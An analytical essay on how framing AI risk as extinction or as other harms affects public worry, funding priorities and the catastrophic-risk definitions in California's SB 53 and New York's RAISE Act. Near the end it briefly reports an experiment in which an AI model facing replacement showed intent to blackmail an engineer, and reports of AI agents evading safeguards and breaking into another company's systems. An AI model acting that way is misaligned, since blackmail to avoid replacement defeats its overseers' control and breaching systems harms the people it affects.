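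Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms. Regardless of the headlines, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks. This is strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about present problems, at least in the short term.

The critics could still be right about institutions. A participant can give two problems the highest rating, but a legislature has limited time, and a foundation that funds one project has less money for others. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, whereas the critics are mostly worried about years of news coverage and campaigning.

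### What happened at the Harvard book event

People at a public lecture spend much longer on the arguments than someone who reads a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes and then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, followed by 13 minutes of audience questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

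The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event. They used AI Impacts' basic question, but asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. After the event, 29 of them chose a higher risk, 6 chose a lower one and 54 gave the same answer as before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
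|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about the subject before. The result for experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be due to chance.

Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, although the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9. Participants chose from seven ranges, and each answer was counted as the midpoint of its range. The median therefore had to jump from 50, the midpoint of the 40–60 per cent range, to 70, the midpoint of the next. The ranges also raised very low estimates, since someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose "under 5 per cent", which counted as 2.5 per cent.

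The survey is good evidence that some participants changed their answers within a little over an hour, but weaker evidence about why. It had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on another subject and answered the same questions twice. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to a persuasive speaker and knew what the organisers were studying. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to give the expected answer but doesn't remove it. Others may have changed their answers because they had another chance to think about the question.

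The audience was unusual too. People who choose to attend a lecture with that title are likely to be interested in the danger already, and 57 per cent of those who completed both surveys put the risk at 40 per cent or higher before it began. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, so the results may leave out people whom the speaker annoyed or bored. Participants rated their earlier familiarity with the subject only after the event. Those who had just changed their minds may have decided that they hadn't known much about it, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

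The survey also cannot show whether extinction is a more persuasive subject than, say, AI-assisted dictatorship, because everyone heard the same talk. To compare the two messages, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear one or the other.

### From worry to support for policies

A poll can make the public look more or less worried depending on which outcome it mentions. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles, 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it was likely to advance beyond human control. The answers are compatible, because AI could escape control without destroying anyone, but a newspaper or campaign can quote whichever figure suits it.

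Changes in the answers a poll offers can make it hard to follow opinion over time. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll from September 2026 in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. This doesn't show that concern had risen from 53 per cent a year earlier, because a person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely.

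Different groups can also give very different answers to identical wording. In 2023, many AI researchers and executives signed a statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In surveys listed by Kestin and Soares, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the statement in 2023, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Among people at the book event, agreement had little room to rise, going from 93 per cent before the talk to 96 per cent afterwards, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

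In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, people who saw more risk from AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning some advanced systems (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). People who trusted government more also tended to support regulation more, while those who had more trust in AI companies or in the technology tended to support it less.

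These correlations can't show that a frightening message would increase support for a ban. Distrust of technology companies, for example, may lead someone both to think AI is dangerous and to want to restrict it. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), cited by Bullock and colleagues, in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. The same message might not work on everyone, and a message about extinction might persuade a different group.

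People who agree about a harm often disagree about the remedy. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Of these officials, 48 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their area. Retraining programmes seemed beneficial to 76 per cent, but only 24 per cent said the same of a universal basic income, which would also help people who lost their jobs. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of the risks but disagreed about the policies.

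AI researchers are also divided about policy. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent wanted society to put more effort into AI safety research. Asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. Opinion may have moved towards caution in the two years between the surveys, but Cybernews surveyed far fewer people and asked about the most powerful models instead of AI progress in general, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much of the difference is a change of mind.

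Events can matter more than wording. Hatz and colleagues asked officials the same questions before and after the release of ChatGPT, and the share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. The researchers can't be certain that ChatGPT caused the increase, since much else happened that year, but wording can't explain it because the questions didn't change.

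### Saying and doing

All these surveys and experiments measure what people say. Respondents can agree that AI risk should be a global priority without giving anything up, whereas a donor has to give up money and a voter may have to choose between a candidate's AI policy and her tax policy. Someone could sincerely support a halt to AI development and never vote on that basis.

Everyday behaviour doesn't reveal much about whether people sincerely hold the fears they report either. SmarterArticles contrasts the 53 per cent of Americans who think AI is likely to destroy humanity with the 85 per cent of chatbot users in the same poll who find chatbots at least somewhat helpful. These answers are compatible, because a person who fears AI may reasonably think that giving up her chatbot wouldn't affect whether humanity survives. A vote or a donation would be a better test, because people vote and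 donate to change what governments or organisations do.

Elected officials have more opportunity than most survey respondents to act on their opinions. But 57 per cent of the officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent didn't feel well enough informed to make them, so many who say they support regulation may never have to vote on it.

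## Have changes of framing moved money or law?

Grants and laws are a harder test of framing's effects than survey answers. To show that a new framing changed funding, a researcher would have to find funders who adopted it, compare their grants before and after, and rule out other causes.

A comparison group would help rule out other causes. Suppose a foundation comes to see permanent dictatorship as nearly as bad as extinction, and raises the share of its grants that goes to preventing dictatorship from 5 to 20 per cent. A second foundation follows the same news but keeps its old framing, and raises its share from 5 to 15 per cent. The news then probably explains 10 points of the first foundation's increase, which leaves 5 for the framing. For laws, a researcher can compare successive drafts and look for the reasons sponsors and committees gave for each change.

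### The turn away from extinction

Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that people who have identified as effective altruists and longtermists for years now more often work on dangers that would probably leave humanity alive, such as a small group gaining extreme power. A decade ago, she writes, they very often focused on events that would kill everyone.

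This is her impression, and she doesn't support it with a count of jobs or grants. In a comment on the post, Tobias Häberli agreed that priorities had shifted over the past two years. But he thought effective altruists had been unusually focused on extinction just before that, and he remembered more talk of positive visions for the future a decade ago. If he is right, part of the shift is a return to older interests.

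Hutchinson lists several possible causes besides new arguments about which outcomes matter:

- *Alignment looks more promising.* Ten years ago, it seemed possible that AI would never understand human goals. Current models can often work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. More people also work on alignment, so one more researcher may add less.
- *AI progress has been steady and fairly fast.* If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan how to seize control of it. At the present pace, a few people may have time to make such plans before governments can respond.
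- *American politics has changed.* The federal government seems unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers. Turmoil on OpenAI's board also made people more aware that some leaders in the industry want power.
- *The coalition has grown.* Many newer allies don't share longtermists' concern for the very distant future, and more of them find concentrated power plausible than find extinction plausible. Longtermists therefore have a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to emphasise it.

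Changes in AI or politics could redirect money even if nobody's framing changed. Suppose a planner thinks an AI takeover and a permanent human dictatorship are equally bad, and a grant can lower either risk by a hundredth of its current size. If she puts the risk of takeover at 20 per cent and of dictatorship at 2 per cent, the grant does ten times as much good against takeover. If new evidence leads her to put both at 8 per cent, the grant does equal good against either, even though she still thinks the two outcomes are equally bad.

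If the growth of the coalition caused the change of framing, rather than the other way round, then longtermists found new allies first and adopted the framing that suits them afterwards. Hutchinson is inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than she used to, but worries that she is partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist" without fully understanding the reasons for it.

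The timing also gives little support to the idea that framing caused the shift. One commenter suggested that people had come to see how much better the best futures could be than ordinary survival. Hutchinson replied that Ben Garfinkel was already making that argument in the late 2010s. The argument came before the shift, so something else must explain the delay. More people may have read it recently, partly because MacAskill and Forethought have promoted it, or new facts may have made it more persuasive.

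Another commenter suggested that people had become more worried about s-risks and the suffering of wild animals, and therefore less sure that survival is good. Hutchinson said longtermists were discussing both subjects before 2015. She also thinks the strongest arguments about s-risks concern misaligned AI, so they wouldn't explain why people began to worry more about humans holding too much power.

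The group of people who call themselves longtermists may have changed. If 60 of 100 longtermists work on extinction and 30 of those stop using the label, the share working on extinction falls from 60 to 43 per cent even though nobody has changed jobs. One commenter thought something like this had happened because people working on extinction came to see the word "longtermist" as a liability. Hutchinson says she meant people who kept the label but changed their work. Only a record of what the same people did over several years could distinguish between these explanations.

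Work on concentrated power does not always come from a new framing. A dictator who relies on AI to stay in power might hand it more and more control, which would make an AI takeover easier. Someone who cares only about extinction could therefore fund work against dictatorship. Some measures also help with both dangers, and Hutchinson gives the examples of a pause in AI development and better protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

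At least one new programme is a counterexample. Häberli's organisation, Pivotal, had just announced a fellowship in defence against biological threats, which he described as more singularly focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects. He said longtermist arguments, in a weak form, were central to his motivation. His statement is direct evidence that an outcome framing can influence what someone works on, though it concerns one person and a framing he may have held for years.

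### A survey of sixteen people

MacAskill offered some evidence for the shift in a comment on Hutchinson's post. At the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, he asked people to rank nine areas by priority for assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and sixteen answered.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
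| 3 (tied) | AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tied) | Governance after the arrival of human-level AI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | The wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade, a form of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate |
| 9 | Space governance |

MacAskill warned of "massive caveats" because the sample was tiny and the respondents were probably not typical of attendees. He combined the answers into Borda scores, which give an area more points the higher each person ranks it. With nine areas, one respondent who moves an area from last place to first adds eight points to its score, so a few different respondents could change a close result.

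Even a large, representative survey with these results could show a change only if someone had asked the same question earlier. The question also concerns where the next person should work, so a respondent might choose concentrated power because so few people work on it now, while still thinking misaligned AI deserves far more researchers in total.

If these sixteen people are any guide, the interest is mostly in concentrated power and in how societies will govern themselves and make decisions, rather than in improving the quality of the future generally. The rights of AI systems and space governance also belong to that broader agenda, but they came seventh and ninth in the ranking, below biological risks, which Mogensen considers the most likely route to total extinction.

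### Guesses about money

In the same comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill guessed that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on AI-enabled concentration of power. He adjusted for quality and counted only resources from effective altruists and the AI safety community. He sees the recent interest in concentrated power partly as a correction to this imbalance.

The ratio is an advocate's guess, and he did not present it as a calculation from grants. It also describes one moment, so it can't show whether money has moved. If AI safety gets $100 million and work on concentrated power gets $1 million, doubling the smaller budget would transform that field but only raise its share of the total from about 1 to 2 per cent. Longtermists' priorities could therefore change considerably while the overall distribution of money barely changed.

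MacAskill and Trammell estimate that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on Surviving. This matches the earlier range but isn't strong independent support for it, because MacAskill also calls this figure a "rough guesstimate" and it compares different areas of work. Flourishing includes space law, the rights of AI systems and much else in addition to concentrated power, and Surviving includes protection against pandemics.

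The ratio also depends on which organisations a researcher counts. As MacAskill points out, many people work to prevent autocracy, but very few study how to prevent military coups that use AI. Work on concentrated power would therefore look well funded if the count included every group defending democracy, but almost nonexistent if it included only groups working on AI-enabled coups.

Relabelling grants could look like a change in spending. In his comment on the post, MacAskill again treats AI safety as a way to improve the future rather than to prevent extinction. He gives a less than 1 per cent chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth's life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50 per cent chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He thinks fewer of the latter events would have predictable effects. A foundation that accepted this view might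 move its alignment grants from "preventing extinction" to "improving the future" in its annual report while still giving the same researchers the same money. Grant data can therefore show a real change in spending only if every year's grants are sorted by the same definitions.

Outcome framings determine spending at Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund because the fund has committed to following a formula that weights different worldviews. Changing those weights can redirect money even if no estimate of a project's effects changes. The fund is small, and most funders have no such formula, which makes their reasons harder to trace.

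### Which harms do the laws name?

The statement that many AI researchers and executives signed in 2023 names extinction as the danger and gives no smaller threshold. Laws need more precise terms, since a company has to know which risks to assess. At least three American states have passed safety laws for the most powerful models, including California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act.

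SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from September 2025, sets out the full definition. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

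- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The RAISE Act now has almost the same wording. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act in 2026, also sets the threshold at "more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars" in damage. Earlier versions of these laws and the bill that preceded them used other figures.

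| Text | Human harm | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by researchers and executives, 2023 | Extinction | None given |
| SB 1047, early draft | "Mass casualties" from a weapon | At least $500 million |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
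| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

By default, the European Union's AI Act treats a model as posing "systemic risk" if its training used 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators can also consider other features, such as whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. These criteria measure a model's size and reach, whereas the definitions in California and New York start from a number of casualties or dollars.

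### Where did the thresholds come from?

State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047 in California in 2024, a year before SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early draft that already mentioned mass casualties and $500 million in damage. California's bills therefore dealt with catastrophes well short of extinction from the start.

Some critics wanted the bill to name different harms. A letter to Wiener, published by Democrats on the US House Science Committee, criticized SB 1047 as "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". It listed misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes made without consent, environmental damage and job losses as better-established dangers.

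Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but gave different reasons. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI can do. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

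Wiener's next bill, SB 53, still defined catastrophic risk by weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control, and the definition included none of the harms listed in the letter. Companies' obligations changed most. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A company with $100 million in computing costs for a model could have been fined $10 million for a first offence under SB 1047, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

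Two bills can therefore address similar disasters but impose very different requirements on companies. Most of what California's legislators gave up between 2024 and 2025 was in the requirements rather than in the harms the bills covered.

The Assembly committee's analysis uses "marginal risk" to explain which harms SB 53 covers, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology. For example, a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but an advanced AI model might also guide them through making a new one. The same idea explains why the definition excludes information people could easily find elsewhere. The phrase comes from a group of experts whom Newsom asked for advice after his veto.

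Marginal risk explains why the bill names particular capabilities, but not why the threshold is 50 people. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a draft that set it at more than 100. When the committee discussed the bill's scope in September, it gave no reason for the lower number. Wiener's opponents probably didn't ask for the change, since it makes the definition broader. The committee says the amendments it lists as concessions to opponents narrowed the bill. These amendments included dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for the strictest rules from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

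The July thresholds of 100 deaths and $1 billion in property damage are roughly equal at the American government's value of about $10 million per life. This may be a coincidence, particularly as the casualty threshold also counts serious injuries. The September text lowers the number of deaths to 50 but keeps the $1 billion, so the two thresholds no longer match at that value.

New York's change is easier to explain, because its legislators probably took the figure of 50 from California's SB 53. The act's new definition of catastrophic risk matches that law's almost word for word. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the first version defined critical harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The 2026 amendment also brought the act closer to California's law in other ways, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends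 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. It adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million and cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the act with Senator Andrew Gounardes, says in TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025) that it is "focused on catastrophic harms". A New York State Senate release mentions automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread destruction. According to the State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken the act. Sponsors facing such opposition have a reason to name harms that few legislators would dismiss, whatever they think about extinction.

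Warnings about extinction did reach California's legislators. The Assembly committee cites the 2023 statement in its discussion of how people might lose control of AI. But it also cites experiments, including one in which students at MIT used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another, an AI model that was about to be replaced showed an intent to blackmail the engineer responsible. The statement may have helped persuade legislators to take the subject seriously, but the committee's analysis can't show whether they would have acted on the experiments alone.

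### What the definitions leave out

California's and New York's laws cover sudden disasters much better than slow ones, because the harm has to come from a single incident. If an AI system caused 20 separate accidents that each killed 40 people, 800 people would die without any one accident passing the threshold of 50. The July draft of SB 53 counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a prosecutor might have argued that the 20 accidents should be treated as one.

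Gradual disempowerment fits the definition even less well, because it can happen without anyone dying or any model escaping its owner's control. A threshold in deaths or dollars doesn't help a planner who considers this future an enormous loss.

Concentrated power is also mostly outside the definition, although California's Assembly committee quotes a warning that people in control of powerful AI may use it to suppress dissent and spread propaganda. The committee lists this as a systemic risk, along with job losses and the dominance of a few large companies. The definition doesn't mention any of these risks by name. A leader who used obedient AI to take power without bloodshed would probably stay below the casualty threshold, and the AI would not have evaded its user's control. Both laws also exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so even a deadly federal use of AI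 might fall outside the definition if it was lawful.

Marginal risk doesn't fully explain this omission. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, and AI could remove that obstacle where older technology could not. A more likely reason is that courts can count deaths and estimate property damage but would struggle to decide how much power is too much, though the committee doesn't give this reason.

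The definition also leaves out the suffering of digital minds. The thresholds refer to people and property, so a company that ran a trillion suffering programs would not create a catastrophic risk under either law unless it also endangered people or property. If the programs counted as the company's property, damage to them would count as a loss to the owner, but their suffering would still not count.

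The definition also doesn't distinguish between disasters above the threshold. A weapon that could kill 51 people and one that could kill everyone both create a catastrophic risk, although a planner who puts human survival first would see an enormous difference between them. Companies may set several levels of danger in their own safety plans, but neither law requires them to treat extinction as a separate level. A planner focused on survival still has a reason to welcome a low threshold, because it makes companies look for dangerous capabilities before those capabilities could threaten everyone.

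Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, the state legislator behind Illinois's AI safety law, have since asked leading AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement to pace frontier AI*). California's and New York's laws don't require this. The proposal followed reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The legislators called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". OpenAI was also unveiling GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. Wiener's and Bores's laws already named cyberattacks and loss of control, so the two men could ask for more without changing their view of which outcomes matter.
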